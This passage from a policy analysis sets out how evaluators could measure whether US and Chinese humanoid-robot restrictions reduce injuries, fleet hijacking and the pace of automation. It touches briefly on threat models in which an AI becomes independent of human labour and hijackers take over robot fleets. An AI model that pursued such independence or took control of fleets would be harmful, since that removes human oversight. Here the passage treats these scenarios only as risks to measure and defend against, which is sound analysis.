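The register should also record which robots can work without a connection. Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026) suggests that the American restrictions could speed up a move to local AI, which runs on the robot itself. Local AI would reduce dependence on remote servers, but a robot that uses it may still get its updates from the same server as thousands of others.

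Independent laboratories should test American, foreign and exempted robots with the same attacks. They should buy the robots through ordinary sellers so that manufacturers cannot prepare special units. They would also have to allow for small samples. If a laboratory finds no serious flaw in ten American models, the true share of flawed models could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Even a good test may miss a well-hidden backdoor, so the decision to exclude a distrusted manufacturer will always rest partly on judgement.

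There is less research here than on accidents. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most concerned physical safety, while fewer dealt with cybersecurity or standards.

Operators can measure how long it takes to disable a fleet only by running drills, and the robots that take longest to stop matter most. In a hypothetical drill with 10,000 robots, operators stop 9,900 within one minute but take six hours to reach the last 100. In a real attack, the hijacker would control the 9,900 for a total of 165 robot-hours and the last 100 for 600. That last 1% would account for nearly four fifths of the total, although the average stopping time would be under five minutes. Operators should also run the drill without the manufacturer's network, since a hijacker might control it.

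### Signs that a restriction is buying time

Delay is the hardest outcome to measure, but evaluators can partly make up for not knowing what would have happened without a rule by publishing a forecast before it takes full effect. Suppose they expect factories worldwide to make 200,000 humanoids in 2028, with a plausible range of 100,000 to 400,000, and the factories actually make 190,000. If production doubles every year, the 5% shortfall is a delay of about four weeks, but it is far too small to distinguish from forecast error.

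The same figure could rule out a two-year delay caused by the restriction. Such a delay would mean that factories would otherwise have made 760,000 humanoids, nearly twice the top of the range. Production totals can therefore rule out large delays, but evidence for small ones has to come from individual orders, prices and factories.

The totals must be worldwide and cover all types of robot. According to Exame's *Da fábrica à guerra* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics counted 354,226 industrial robots installed in China in 2025, about 59% of the world total. That implies roughly 600,000 worldwide, many times the number of humanoids. Many of the industrial robots are fixed arms, which neither country's rule covers but which could replace people in mines and chip factories.

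To show what effect its licensing has, China's commerce ministry would have to publish the number of applications, approvals, refusals and withdrawals, with quantities, destinations and waiting times. Even complete figures would leave out buyers who never applied. They would also include little about finished humanoids, because the criteria reported by Global Times exclude most two-legged robots.

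For each refused order, evaluators should record how long the buyer took to obtain a part that worked as well, not just how long it took another supplier to offer one. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* includes questions about which components only one producer makes and others would struggle to copy, and where the equipment for making components comes from. Answering them would show where a control could last. The answers would also help test a warning from American agencies, issued on 30 November and reported by The Straits Times, that Beijing is trying to stop American companies from diversifying their supply chains. If those companies find new suppliers within months, any such effort is failing.

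Evaluators should track both actuator prices that UA.News reports, the Chinese price of $22,000 and the foreign price of $58,000, not only the $36,000 gap between them. The gap would halve if the foreign price fell to $40,000, which would suggest that new suppliers were undermining the restriction. It would also halve if the Chinese price rose to $40,000, which could mean that robots were becoming more expensive everywhere.

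**Robot quality.** At the end of her interview with Lee, Cotra said that over the next two to three years she wants to see one graph of how robot hands improve and another of how fast factories make humanoids. She also asked whether someone could build a great hand for $100 million, or whether nobody knows how. If companies know how but see too little profit, a restriction that reduces sales could delay better hands. If they don't know how, lost research would matter more than lower sales.

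Lee would watch cost and repairability most closely. He points out that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned machines, with bigger knobs for example. A measure based only on hands could therefore miss the kind of robot that changes his forecast. Useful figures would include working hours between repairs, the labour needed for each repair, and how much of that labour people still do.

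Cotra expects general-purpose control models to get noticeably better at handling small changes in their surroundings in the next couple of years, and she would push back her forecast for the robot route if they stagnated. The funding call on robotics includes a related question about how far progress carries over between driverless cars, drones, industrial robots and humanoids. If it carries over easily, a restriction on legged robots will do little to slow progress in the models that control them.

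To measure how much AI still depends on people, Cotra proposes mapping every step of AI production, starting with how automated the chip maker TSMC and the power industry are now. The next step would be to track how many people could disappear without affecting the AI systems. The map should also include robot factories.

Average labour hours could be a misleading measure of how much a factory depends on people. A chip factory might cut its labour per chip by 90% and still stop within days if nobody came to repair it. A better test is how long a factory or power station can run with nobody on site, and which jobs must be done to keep it running. Operators could collect some of this data from night shifts, strikes and planned drills. If a robot restriction is delaying automation, people should keep doing these jobs for longer than forecasters expected in every country that makes the relevant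 goods.

### Four common errors

Officials may overstate the harm a restriction prevents if they count every robot kept out. Suppose an import bar blocks 5,000 sales, and 3,500 of the buyers choose an older authorised model, 1,000 buy an American robot and 500 buy none. Most of the blocked robots have then been replaced by others, and the older models may be less secure than the ones the government blocked. If most of the 5,000 would have been used in laboratories, few would have come near the public.

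A rule can also get credit for a trend that was already under way. Annual robot injury claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have contributed. But the study has no comparison group and cannot show whether people worked fewer hours near robots. Injury rates across American manufacturing also more than halved over roughly the same period, and the pandemic closed many factories in 2020, the last year of the data. Robot sales could be misread in the same way. China's economic planners have warned of a bubble in humanoids, so if sales collapse in 2027, both governments' rules may get credit for a decline that happened because the boom ended.

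A restriction can reduce the number of robots in one country without reducing the number in the world. If American companies buy 2,000 fewer humanoids and Chinese companies buy 2,000 more, the world total is unchanged. The American figure is the right one for assessing injuries in American warehouses, but a catastrophic threshold that an AI could reach anywhere has to be compared with the global figure.

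Finally, a fair test of a delay is to name in advance the safety work that the extra time should allow, and then check whether anyone finished it. Without this test, people may treat any delay as a benefit. Suppose a restriction delays the wide use of humanoids from 2028 to 2030. If ISO 25785-1 arrives on time in 2028, companies will have two years to adopt the standard before wide use begins. If the standard also slips by two years because engineers have fewer robots to test, the delay will have done nothing to reduce injuries.

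### Matching claims to evidence

Officials and advocates should claim no more than the evidence supports. As of late 2026, neither the American bar nor the Chinese licensing rule has evidence beyond the first row of this table.

| Outcome | Evidence | Strength | Fair claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | The rule is in force, or officials have counted blocked sales | None for safety | "Fewer of these new robots can be sold here" or "exporters now need a licence" |
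| Injuries | No injuries over a known number of relevant hours | Limited | "The injury rate is probably below 3 divided by those hours" |
| Injuries | The rate fell after the rule, with no comparison group | Weak | "Injuries fell, but we do not know why" |
| Injuries | The rate fell more than in similar places without the rule | Moderate | "The rule probably reduced injuries here" |
| Injuries | The result repeats as other places adopt the rule, and includes the people who replaced robots | Strong | "The rule reduces injuries for the same work" |
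| Hijacking | No mass attack has happened | Very weak | "We know of no such attack" |
| Hijacking | Robots pass independent tests, and a drill stops the fleet quickly | Moderate | "These robots resist the attacks we tried, and operators can stop them within a stated time" |
| Hijacking | The largest group behind one channel also shrinks compared with similar fleets outside the rule | Strong | "The rule reduced how many robots one attack can reach" |
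| Delay | Robot numbers fall in one country | Weak | "This country may get these robots later" |
| Delay | Worldwide production stays well below a published forecast, and refused buyers cannot find substitutes | Moderate | "The rule probably delayed robots worldwide" |
| Delay | There is also evidence that robots are the last missing input and that no other route opens first | The best available, but still uncertain | "The rule may have delayed a catastrophic threshold" |
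| Delay | Researchers also finish safety work in the extra time, and developers adopt it | The best available, but still uncertain | "The rule may have made a catastrophe less likely" |
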